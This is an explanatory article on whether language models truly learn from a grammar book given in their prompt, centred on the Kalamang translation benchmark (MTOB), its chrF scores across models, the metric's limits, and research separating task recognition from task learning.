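# Learning a new language from a grammar book in context: what it shows about skills gained after training

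## What does it mean for a language model to learn from a book in its prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's use of material in its prompt to do a task, with no change to the model itself. The material can be a few solved examples, a manual or a whole book. In one demanding test, researchers give a model a linguist's grammar of a language that is almost absent from its training data, then ask it to translate sentences into and out of that language. If the model translates well, it seems to have gained, while in use, a skill that training did not give it. The experiments try to settle whether that description is right. The answer also matters to developers who test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, because those tests could miss an ability that the model gains later from a document.

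A little-documented language is a good test of whether a model can learn from a book in its prompt, because the book is close to the only source the model has. Most of what a user might put in a prompt repeats material that the model already processed in training. If a model plays chess well after reading a primer, for instance, that proves little about the primer. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that over half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, yet most have almost no other text that a model could train on. Such a language also suits the test because researchers can check the model's translations.

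### Training and context

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly in languages with plenty of written material. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of text, such as a thousand translated sentences. After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

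A model's context is all the text it can read while it produces an answer, including the user's prompt, and it changes from one use to the next. A zero-shot prompt asks for the task with no examples or reference material, so the result reflects what the weights alone can do. If the same model translates better once the prompt includes a grammar, the grammar caused the improvement. The improvement lasts only while the grammar is in the context, and without it the next translation is as poor as before. A person who closes a textbook keeps some of it, so "learning" means less here than in a classroom. It refers to better performance with the material present, and leaves open whether the model worked something out from the book or the book only cued knowledge already in the weights.

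A whole book needs a long context. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aycock and colleagues counted about 99,600 tokens in the grammar used in most of these experiments, counting each word as one. The actual number is higher because models split unfamiliar words into several tokens. The book did not fit into the 128,000-token context of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It did fit into the million-token context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from the same year.

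### Kalamang and its grammar

The language is Kalamang. According to *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser, 2022), about 130 people speak it, all of them over thirty, in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the west coast of New Guinea in Indonesia. Parents no longer pass the language on, and Visser expects it to die out within about fifty years. Its relatives are other small languages of the region, so a model gets little of the help that knowing Spanish might give it with an undocumented Spanish dialect. But Kalamang has borrowed some words from Malay, such as *bisa* ("can") and *harus* ("must"), which any model trained on Indonesian text has processed many times.

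Eline Visser's book is the first full grammar of the language. It grew out of a doctoral thesis at Lund University, eleven months of fieldwork and more than 15 hours of recorded speech, and it has 547 pages plus front matter. Like other reference grammars, it describes sounds, word forms and sentence structure. It starts with consonants, vowels and stress, then covers nouns, pronouns, numerals, possession, verbs, negation and the joining of clauses. Storytelling and a short section on swearing and cursing appear near the end. More than a thousand translated examples illustrate the rules. The appendices include a list of word parts that cannot stand alone and a word list of about 65 pages.

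This book is written for linguists. It has no exercises or graded lessons, and a chapter may assume terms that the book doesn't fully explain until two hundred pages later. Someone translating with it could look up words, copy the pattern of a similar example or apply a stated rule. In the version that Aycock and colleagues prepared, translated examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the text, and the rest is explanation. We can't tell from a good translation alone which part of the book helped.

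### One sentence, part by part

Linguists usually print an example in three lines. The first line splits the sentence into meaningful parts, the second gives each part a gloss, which is a label for its meaning or grammatical function, and the third gives a free translation. Aycock and colleagues reproduce the sentence *bal se sor=at na ma se nan=i koyet* from Visser's book, translated as "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." An equals sign marks a part that attaches to the word before it.

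| Kalamang | Gloss | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| *bal* | dog | The dictionary |
| *se* | IAM ("already") | The dictionary, and a rule for its effect on the verb |
| *sor=at* | fish=OBJ | The dictionary for *sor*, a rule for the object marker *=at* |
| *na* | consume | The dictionary: "eat" or "drink" |
| *ma* | 3SG (third person singular) | The dictionary: "he", "she" or "it" |
| *se* | IAM | As above |
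| *nan=i* | consume=PLNK (predicate linker) | The dictionary for *na*, rules for the added *n* and for *=i* |
| *koyet* | finish | The dictionary, and a rule for *=i koyet* as a pair |

Somebody with only a dictionary gets "dog already fish consume he already consume finish" and can guess that the dog ate the fish, since the reverse is unlikely. Somebody who also knows the rule for *=at* doesn't have to guess. In Visser's account, every object takes this marker except an object that carries the topic marker *me*. The usual order is subject, object, verb, but speakers can also move the object to the front, and *=at* then shows which noun is the object. If *=at* were on *bal* (dog) instead of *sor* (fish), the sentence would mean that the fish ate the dog.

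Applying the rule takes some care. The marker applies to the whole phrase but normally attaches to its last word, so in *kewe tumun=at* ("small house", as an object) it goes on *tumun*, "small", rather than *kewe*, "house". Adding the marker can also change the sounds of a word. *Karek*, "string", loses its final *k* and becomes *kareat* as an object. Ordinary text has no equals sign to show where the noun ends, and a reader who looks up *kareat* in the dictionary will not find it.

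The end of the sentence depends even more on rules. On their own, *nan* and *koyet* mean "consume" and "finish". Together with *=i*, they show that one action is complete before another begins. The "after" in the translation comes from this pattern, since no single word in the sentence means "after". The meaning of *se* also depends on the words around it. Visser translates it as "already" or with an English perfect, but combined with a negated verb it means "not any more". Giving is the extreme case because there is no verb to look up. *Ma ma*, literally "he he", means that he gives him something.

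A word list and common sense help a lot in translating some Kalamang sentences and not at all with others. To show that a model is using grammar, an experiment needs enough sentences where they don't help, and a scoring method that can tell correct grammar from incorrect grammar.

### How a translation gets its score

Aycock and colleagues gave up on human judges because proficient speakers of Kalamang are hard to engage. Researchers mostly rely on automatic scores, which compare a model's translation with a reference translation. They use two here, chrF and its successor chrF++, both developed by the computational linguist Maja Popović.

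The calculation of chrF, which *Out of the BLEU* (2022) sets out in a study of scores for computer code, starts from short runs of characters. Take every run of one character in the two texts, then every run of two, and so on up to six, ignoring spaces. For each length, precision is the share of runs in the model's translation that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of runs in the reference that also occur in the translation. Average the six precisions to get P and the six recalls to get R. Then

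chrF = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

*Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022) explains that the number b sets how much more recall counts than precision. The standard choice is b = 2, which gives 5PR / (4P + R). With precision P = 0.6 and recall R = 0.5, the result is 1.5 / 2.9, or about 0.52, which papers report as 52 on a scale from 0 to 100. Swapping the two values raises the score to 58. Leaving out part of the reference therefore lowers the score more than adding extra text does.

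Because chrF compares characters, a translation with the right stem and the wrong ending still earns partial credit, which is useful for a language that builds words from many parts. But overlap in spelling can be a poor measure of closeness in meaning. If the reference is "the dog ate the fish", the translation "the fish ate the dog" gets a chrF of about 75, since nearly all the short runs of letters are the same. The translation "a dog has eaten fish" gets about 26, yet it is a fair rendering of the first half of the Kalamang sentence, because Kalamang has no articles and *se* often corresponds to an English perfect. The higher-scoring translation reverses who ate whom, a mistake that a model could make by ignoring *=at* altogether and still score about 75.

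For chrF++, Popović added single words and pairs of neighbouring words to the runs of characters, which gives eight precisions and eight recalls to average. Aycock and colleagues prefer it because word pairs capture some of the word order. But the reversed sentence in the example contains all the right words and three of the four right pairs, so its score rises to 78, while the fair translation's score drops to 25. These are single short sentences chosen to be awkward, and such accidents partly cancel out over a whole test set. *ParsTranslit* (2025) cites Popović's finding that chrF++ follows human ratings of translations more closely than chrF does. Still, a model that has grasped a rule may score only a few points higher than one that has not, or no higher at all.

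The same score can also mean different things on different tests, and the direction of translation alone can shift scores a great deal. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same set of Nepali and English sentences with no reference material, it scored 42.5 on chrF++ into Nepali and 65.2 into English. Part of that gap surely reflects the model's better English, but some of it comes from the measure, because the two directions compare strings in different languages, with different scripts and word lengths. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone how much each factor contributes.

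The reference translations also matter. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+, a widely used translation test, in four languages. In Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, the checker found only one of the 50 sentences correct. Translation models that the team trained on good, natural Jinghpaw did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on the team's own test set. A low score can therefore mean a bad translation or a bad reference. Scores are informative when compared across tests that change only the material in the prompt and keep the same sentences, translation direction and measure. Even the Kalamang studies use different measures. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, who built the original translation test on Visser's grammar, scored it with chrF, and Aycock and colleagues used chrF++.

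## How does the Kalamang test work, and how have models scored?

Tanzer and colleagues, including Visser, published the Kalamang test, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), in 2023. A model receives Visser's grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and a set of parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations). It then translates sentences held back from that material.

### What goes into the prompt

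The word list gives each Kalamang word a part of speech and a short English description. Aycock and colleagues count 3,813 entries in it. They also count 400 sentence pairs, while Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues count 375 in *Cartridges* (2025). The grammar contains about a thousand other translated examples, so a model given only the book still has plenty of translated Kalamang to imitate. The test has 50 sentences to translate from Kalamang into English and 50 from English into Kalamang.

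For each test sentence, a program builds a prompt from an instruction, the study material and the sentence. The model writes a translation, and the program scores it, originally with chrF. The program then starts again with an empty context and the same material, so the model can't gain experience over the 50 sentences. The long prompts make the test expensive. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax's report on its own models, says the prompt with the whole book is about 133,000 tokens long. At that length, a model must process more than 6.6 million tokens to produce 50 short translations in one direction. Aycock and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro because Pro cost too much.

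### From excerpts to the whole book

When the test came out, most models had contexts far too short for the book, so researchers had to choose what to leave out. One solution is retrieval, in which a program searches the material for passages that resemble the test sentence and puts only those in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) still uses retrieval with small models. Its prompts contain two dictionary entries for each word of the sentence, three or five sentence pairs and two passages from the grammar. The program picks them by longest common subsequence, the longest series of letters that two strings share in the same order. This can find words that an exact look-up misses, such as the dictionary form *karek* for *kareat* ("string", as an object), because both contain the letters k, a, r,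 e in that order.

The search works less well when the spelling of a sentence gives no clue to the grammar rule it uses. In *ma ma*, "he gives him", the only word to search for is the pronoun *ma*. The program will find the entry for "he" but may miss the section that explains how Kalamang expresses giving. The model then has to guess, even if it could have applied the rule after reading it.

The other solution is to cut the book down once and use the same extract for every sentence. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, Tanzer's team prepared an extract of about 50,000 tokens, with an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the whole word list. A longer extract of about 100,000 tokens contains the chapters the team thought most important for translation.

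*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best early system, which used workarounds for its short context, scored 45.8 chrF from English into Kalamang. In 2024 Google gave the entire grammar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a context of a million tokens. It scored 59.1, slightly above the 57.0 scored by a person who had studied the same material. Google changed both the model and the amount of text, so the 13-point gain doesn't show how much of it came from the additional text.

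Two developers who both report a "whole book" score may also have given their models different pages. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the grammar at 484,000 tokens in its original typesetting files, which contain formatting commands as well as text. MiniMax's whole-book prompt is less than a third of that size, and MiniMax describes its contents as parts of a grammar book. Token counts for the same text also vary between models.

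### The rerun with GPT-4.1

Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that also has a million-token context. They varied the material and calculated both chrF and chrF++, from English into Kalamang:

| Condition | chrF | Standard deviation of chrF | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.4 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| "Grammar only" | 44.7 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| "Parallel only" | 56.7 | 3.2 | 54.2 |
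| "Grammar + parallel" | 58.2 | 3.0 | 55.1 |

GPT-4.1 could do almost nothing with Kalamang unaided, but with the material it scored close to Gemini's 59.1. The paper's text gives its reproduced score as 56.6, while the table gives 58.2, but this difference is small compared with the margin of error.

The "grammar only" prompt probably included examples as well as rules. Shaw and colleagues don't spell out what each Kalamang prompt contained, but they do for Kanuri, an African language they tested in the same paper. Every Kanuri prompt with study material included a dictionary. The "grammar" prompt also had the full book, including its translated examples, while the "parallel" prompt had the example sentences extracted from the book.

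If the Kalamang labels followed that convention exactly, "grammar + parallel" would give the model the same sentences twice. More likely, "parallel" refers to MTOB's separate set of about 400 pairs and "grammar" to the complete book. Results from Aycock and colleagues fit this reading. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 38.3 chrF++ with the complete book and the word list, near GPT-4.1's 40.5 for "grammar only" and far above Flash's score with the book's explanations alone. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and test sets differ.

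On this reading, adding the 400 pairs to the book raised the score by 13.5 points, while adding the book to the 400 pairs raised it by 1.5, which is well within the margin of error. The pairs may help so much partly because Tanzer's team split a single collection into the pairs and the test sentences, so the two sets probably resemble each other in length, topic and vocabulary. A model could do well by finding a similar sentence among the pairs and changing a word or two.

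### How it became a test of long context

When developers began to advertise contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, they needed a way to show that their models could use them. The standard test was the "needle in a haystack", in which a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. MiniMax's researchers found this too simple to track their model's progress, so they adopted MTOB as their measure of "long in-context learning". They report that the model's score for translating into Kalamang rose gradually as they trained it to handle longer texts. Meta's *Llama 4* page, which covers two models from April 2025, lists MTOB as the only test under "Long Context".

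The table gives scores for translation from English into Kalamang. The scores from *MiniMax-01* are in chrF. Meta's are presumably in chrF too, though Meta does not name its measure. Meta says its figures come from internal runs.

| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
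| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 | Meta, 2025 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 | Meta, 2025 |

Every model with a zero-shot score gained at least 29 points from the material, so the effect doesn't depend on one developer's model. But models got most of that gain from half the book. Of the seven models that also received the whole book, three improved by two to four points, and four did no better or got worse. This is a problem for a test of long context, because a model that could read only the first half would lose little or nothing. Aycock and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only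 about 800 tokens of example sentences from the book. It scored 38.9 chrF++ translating into Kalamang, compared with 34.4 when given the whole book.

The test did catch one clear failure. MiniMax scored translations into English with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Qwen-Long, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53.1 with half the book but only 32.2 with all of it, barely above its 30.1 with no material. The extra text seems to have erased nearly all the gain from the first half. Developers can learn something from a drop that large, even if they can't from a two-point rise.

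MiniMax's report also ranks models by how much their scores rise when they are given the material. Its own model, MiniMax-Text-01, comes first with a gain of 45.6 points from the whole book, because it scored only 6.0 without material. Its final score of 51.6 is below those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Gemini models. The report suggests that the other models had seen more Kalamang in training. Scores without material can also depend on what a model writes when it can't translate, because a plausible-looking invention shares more letters with the reference than an apology in English does.

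### Results from 2026

No comparable whole-book score appears to exist for the leading models of 2026. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (November 2026) states that even frontier models cannot translate Kalamang without help, but it cites 2023 results from Tanzer and colleagues. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++ when translating Kalamang sentences into English with no material. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.3 with no material and 27.8 with sections of the grammar in its prompt. Context therefore still produces a large gain in a more recent model, though neither of these models is among the strongest available by late 2026.

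Other recent papers use Kalamang to compare methods, often with small models. Šnajdr and colleagues tested translation into Kalamang with Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. It scored 25.6 chrF when given retrieved excerpts, and 34.6 after they had trained it on other languages to use such excerpts. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the 484,000-token version to test a way of compressing a text too long for a model's context. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) used a shorter extract to test a method for moving a text's content into a model's weights. These scores are weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the book today.

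### Fifty short sentences

Aycock and colleagues object that the test sentences are few, short and easy. With only 50 sentences, a score depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Shaw and colleagues estimated this effect by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this a thousand times. The standard deviation for GPT-4.1's best result was 3.0, which gives a 95% range of roughly 52 to 64. Gemini's 59.1, the human learner's 57.0 and the three highest of the seven whole-book scores in the table above fall inside that range. The test can distinguish a model that has the material from one that doesn't, but it can't reliably rank the good models.

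The more serious problem is that a model can get much of its score without learning grammar. Aycock and colleagues report that plain word-for-word substitution scores 18.9 chrF++ when translating into Kalamang, compared with 11.0 for Gemini 1.5 Flash with no material. Gemini scored 29.1 with the word list alone and 43.7 with the book, the word list and the 400 sentence pairs together. The word list alone therefore provided more than half of the total gain, without any grammar rules or full sentences. Asawa and colleagues similarly describe MTOB as testing memorisation more than reasoning that combines several rules.

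Later researchers enlarged the test. Aycock and colleagues merged the two sets of 50 sentences into one set of 100 and used it to test translation in both directions. Ravikumar and colleagues tested 500 sentences from the grammar book itself, which they removed from the material given to the model. That should cut the random error to about a third of that with 50 sentences, if the sentences vary to a similar degree. Ravikumar and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with earlier ones. Their 27.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is lower than the 34.4 that the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored when translating into English with the complete book. The new sentences may be harder, since linguists often pick examples to show unusual constructions, but the model also had less of the book.

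Shaw and colleagues tested harder sentences in Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers, mostly around northeast Nigeria, but very little text online. They wrote two sets of 1,000 English sentences, one around dictionary words and the other around terms from humanitarian aid, and native speakers translated them. With a dictionary and example sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 chrF on the first set and 24.3 on the second. It scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook. All three scores are far below its 58.2 on Kalamang, but the languages and the books differ, so that gap has several possible causes. Within Kanuri, the model was the same and the type of material was similar, and the score was 8 to 13 points lower on the harder sentences.

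The choice of chrF, which largely ignores word order, has mattered less than the choice of sentences. In the GPT-4.1 rerun, using chrF++ lowers every Kalamang score by one to four points but leaves the four conditions in the same order. Aycock and colleagues sensibly switched to chrF++, but the switch would not have changed the main result.

Neither measure can replace a speaker's judgement. For Kanuri, Shaw and colleagues showed native speakers the model's translation next to one by another native speaker, without labels, and asked which sounded more natural. On the team's scale, 100 means the judges chose the model's version as often as the human one. GPT-4.1 with example sentences got about 15 on the dictionary set and 9 on the humanitarian set, although chrF had rated the humanitarian translations higher. That reversal could be chance, since the margins of error are four or five points,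 but both scores are too low for chance to explain, and a chrF of 24 doesn't show how rarely speakers preferred the model's translations. No one has run such a check with native speakers of Kalamang.

None of the repairs to the Kalamang test addresses the fact that its sources are public. Anyone can download Visser's openly licensed grammar and its typesetting files, so a recent model may have been trained on both. The book also contains the 500 sentences that Ravikumar's team used, with their translations. Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem for Kanuri by scanning a 1981 grammar that nobody had digitised and commissioning new test sentences. But Kanuri is not new to the industry either, as Google Translate has supported it since 2024.

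## What would show that a model has learned something new instead of recalling it?

There are three possible explanations for GPT-4.1's large gain on Kalamang: recall, recombination and acquisition.

In recall, the weights already hold the whole skill and the context only cues it. A model that trained on Visser's book might translate badly with none of the book in context, then do well once a few pages cue the rest. In recombination, the model takes new facts from the context and applies operations it could already perform on other facts. In acquisition, the model performs an operation it previously could not perform on any facts. To tell acquisition from recombination, an experimenter can test the same operation on familiar material, such as Turkish words, without the explanation that teaches it. If the model can already do that, the book supplied only facts.

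Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between choosing a familiar routine, combining familiar rules and inferring an unfamiliar rule. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on supplied documents, such as the laws of invented countries, and defines its subject as using reasoning the model already has on new knowledge. That is recombination, which can be hard, as the best model solved 23.7% of the tasks.

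### A word, an ending and an unknown construction

A model translates *sor* by finding it in the word list and copying "fish". It has processed bilingual lists for many other languages, so only the entry is new. Translating the word this way is recombination, or recall if the model retained the entry from training.

Most of the object marker *=at* is familiar too, though it looks more like a new skill. Many languages put an ending on the object. In Japanese, the topic marker *wa* replaces the object marker, much as Kalamang leaves out *=at* when the object carries *me*. The Turkish word *köpek* ("dog") becomes *köpeği* as an object, so its final *k* changes before the ending, a little like the *k* that disappears in *kareat*. A model that handles Japanese and Turkish has to learn the Kalamang ending and which of these conditions apply, which is again recombination, but with more steps than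 a dictionary look-up.

Familiarity seems to help. *UNVEILING* (2025) compared models' scores on linguistics olympiad puzzles with a measure of how English-like each puzzle was. The correlation was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for GPT-4. Both are modest, and English-like puzzles may be easier for reasons other than familiarity.

A construction found in no language the model knows is the best candidate for something newly learned. *Anything Goes?* (2025) uses the term "unattested languages" for languages that are conceivable but that nobody has found. Even with an unfamiliar construction, the model may already know the operation it requires. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) gives the example of an English in which speakers say every sentence four times. No community talks like that, but any model can already copy a sentence. Kalamang's way of expressing giving without a verb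 raises the same doubt. Russian leaves out "is" in the present tense, so a model that knows Russian has already had to supply missing verbs.

A model's failure to apply a strange rule from its prompt is also hard to interpret, because the model might find that rule hard to learn by any route. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) found that models often struggle with altered languages of an unlikely type even after training on them.

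A book has to explain a new operation in terms of ones the reader already understands. A textbook, for example, teaches long division through multiplication and subtraction. Strictly speaking, the pupil is recombining familiar steps, but we would still say the pupil has learned long division. The difference between recombining old skills and acquiring a new one is therefore partly a matter of degree. It depends on how many familiar steps the model has to combine, and on whether it could have combined them without the explanation.

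### Recognising a familiar task

Two accounts of in-context learning deal with a simpler kind of prompt, a short list of solved examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that the parts of a document are related. A biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what sort of document it has been given, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call the document's concept. Given a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model infers that the task is to give nationalities and writes "Polish".

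With a finite set of concepts, the prediction is a weighted average:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts from pretraining. Each example in the prompt shifts the weight p(concept | prompt) towards the concepts that make the example likely. Suppose a wrong concept makes every example half as likely as the right one does. After ten examples, its weight relative to the right concept has fallen by a factor of 1,024. The model then in effect uses only the right concept, which it learned in pretraining and not from the examples.

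Xie's team tested this on small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The training text was 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) predicted the right token 60% of the time, and a 16-layer transformer did so 85% of the time. The team then generated prompts from five new random concepts. In-context learning failed on these prompts, no matter how many examples they contained.

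This cleanly demonstrates recognition without learning, but training on only five concepts does little to push a model toward anything more general. The mathematical argument also assumes that the prompt's task is among the pretraining concepts. It proves that recognition can produce in-context learning but doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Xie and colleagues suggest one in which a model that learned meaning and syntax separately might use general operations, such as copying and reordering, to handle combinations of the two that it had never encountered.

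### Learning a new mapping

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got the opposite result by changing what the model trained on. Each task was a linear function that multiplies each of 20 numbers by its own hidden coefficient and adds up the results. A prompt gives some inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output the model has to predict. The team trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts from about 32 million random functions, then tested it on new functions.

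The model's average error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the fewest that determine the coefficients, and 0.0006 after 40. The team calculated that picking the best of the 32 million sets of coefficients from training would give an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the model's error after 40 examples. Another model trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well as the first, although the best of those sets would give an error of 0.5, so neither model can have been recalling a function.

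The model had spent all 500,000 training steps fitting linear functions. Each new function had coefficients it had to work out, but it did so with an operation it had already learned. Of the three possibilities, this is recombination. Whether language models get comparable practice in using reference books during training is a separate question.

The Bayesian account can explain much of Garg's result if it allows infinitely many concepts. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained on coins whose biases are drawn from the full possible range. A coin with a bias that never came up in training is not really a new task for this network, because it belongs to the same family. A task is substantially new if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. Genewein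 and colleagues argue that for such tasks there may be no prompt that works well enough, in which case changing the weights is necessary.

Genewein and colleagues showed a related limit by training small networks on coins of all biases, then trying to adapt them to a game with just two possible coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. An ideal player strongly favours one coin after a few tosses. No prompt made the networks play ideally, because evidence in the prompt pushes them towards a single bias and can't leave them undecided between exactly two. Changing the weights worked. Both coins were familiar from training, so the difficulty came from the combination. Large language models are far more flexible than these networks, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what would be substantially new to one.

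### Separating the two in language models

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, looked for both mechanisms in real language models. They used 16 sets of classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, and three families of models: GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Prompts contained up to 32 examples, with three kinds of label:

| Condition | Labels on the examples | What it measures |
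|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | Real labels assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently | Learning a new mapping |

With random labels, a model can still tell from the examples that the task is to judge reviews, but it can't learn from them how to judge. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance from eight such examples. Larger models and longer prompts raised the score almost no further. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

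Pan and colleagues call the two abilities task recognition and task learning. Task learning involves less learning than its name suggests, because a model that labels positive reviews "1" has learned a new name for a distinction it already knew, much as a reader of Visser's grammar learns that *=at* marks the object. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

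Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, add that models can still recognize the task from the readable reviews in Pan's abstract condition, so they disguised the reviews instead. In one version, a fixed code replaced some words throughout, so that "school" might always become "apple". In the control, the replacement changed at random each time, so there was no code to learn. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the fixed code and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four tasks, the fixed code gave the higher score in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than eight points. This gap estimates how much the models learned from the prompt. The gap was no larger in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, which fits poorly with Pan's finding that learning grows with model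 size.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces recognition and learning to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When a prompt combines two tasks, each appears to have its own set of learning heads, while recognition heads track the combination. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed number of random processes. One part of the network averages evidence across the sequence into a summary of which process generated it. Over training, the information in that summary grows towards the amount needed to identify the process, which for 64 processes is log2(64), or six bits.

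Training also affects which mechanism a model uses. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that if training contains a fixed set of tasks, the best strategy during training is to treat every prompt as one of them. As the training data for a simple statistical learner grew in a setting with 16 linear tasks, it first answered with the average task, then approximated a general method that also suited new tasks, and finally memorised the 16. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly describes a trade-off between identifying the right known task and handling unknown ones.

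The strict Bayesian account also implies that a model's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as new data arrive, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they do. Recognition may still describe much of what language models do, even if they don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. These experiments don't force a choice between recognition and learning, since the same model can do both. The useful question about Kalamang is how much of the improvement each one explains.

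### What vocabulary can prove

For vocabulary, a counting argument gives a firm answer. Suppose a list pairs 1,000 unknown words with 1,000 meanings, and the pairing is arbitrary, so that the form of a word gives no hint of its meaning. The first word could have any of 1,000 meanings, the second any of the remaining 999, and so on, which makes 1000! possible pairings. Singling out the right one takes

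log2(1000!) ≈ 8,530 bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Somebody who matches the words blindly gets one right on average. General knowledge of languages can't improve on that, because it favours no pairing over any other. A model that uses all the words correctly must have got the 8,530 bits from the prompt, or else from training on this very list. Partial success is nearly as informative. Getting 900 of the 1,000 right still requires about 7,540 bits.

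Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made the same calculation for people in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. An adult who knows 40,000 English words and idioms needs at least 553,809 bits to pair them with their meanings. The formula gives about 40,000 bits for the 3,813 entries in the Kalamang word list. That is a slight overestimate because the list includes Malay loanwords that a model may already know.

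Apart from loanwords, we can safely assume that the link between a word's sound and its meaning is arbitrary. *Meaning to Form* (Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a word's meaning predicts its sounds in 106 languages, using about 1,000 basic concepts. On average, meaning accounted for 1.37% of the information in a word's form, and only 0.2% after allowing for regular differences between nouns, verbs and other classes. At roughly three bits per sound, 1.37% is a quarter of a bit for a six-sound word, or about 250 bits over 1,000 words, which reduces the 8,530 bits only slightly.

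A more serious possibility is that the model trained on the list. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from, so anything the models retained was memorised. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 8,530 bits would fit into some 2,400 weights, and even a small language model has billions. The counting argument therefore works only if we know the list was absent from training, or if we make a new list.

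### Why grammar is different

Grammar contains far less information than vocabulary, and much of it is predictable. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the information in English syntax from 111 textbook sentences. For each sentence, they counted the ways to group its words into nested pairs and took the base-2 logarithm. Three words can be grouped in two ways, which is one bit, and eleven words in 16,796 ways, about 14 bits. The total was 697 bits, with a range from 134 to 1,394, and even the upper figure is a tiny fraction of the figure for vocabulary.

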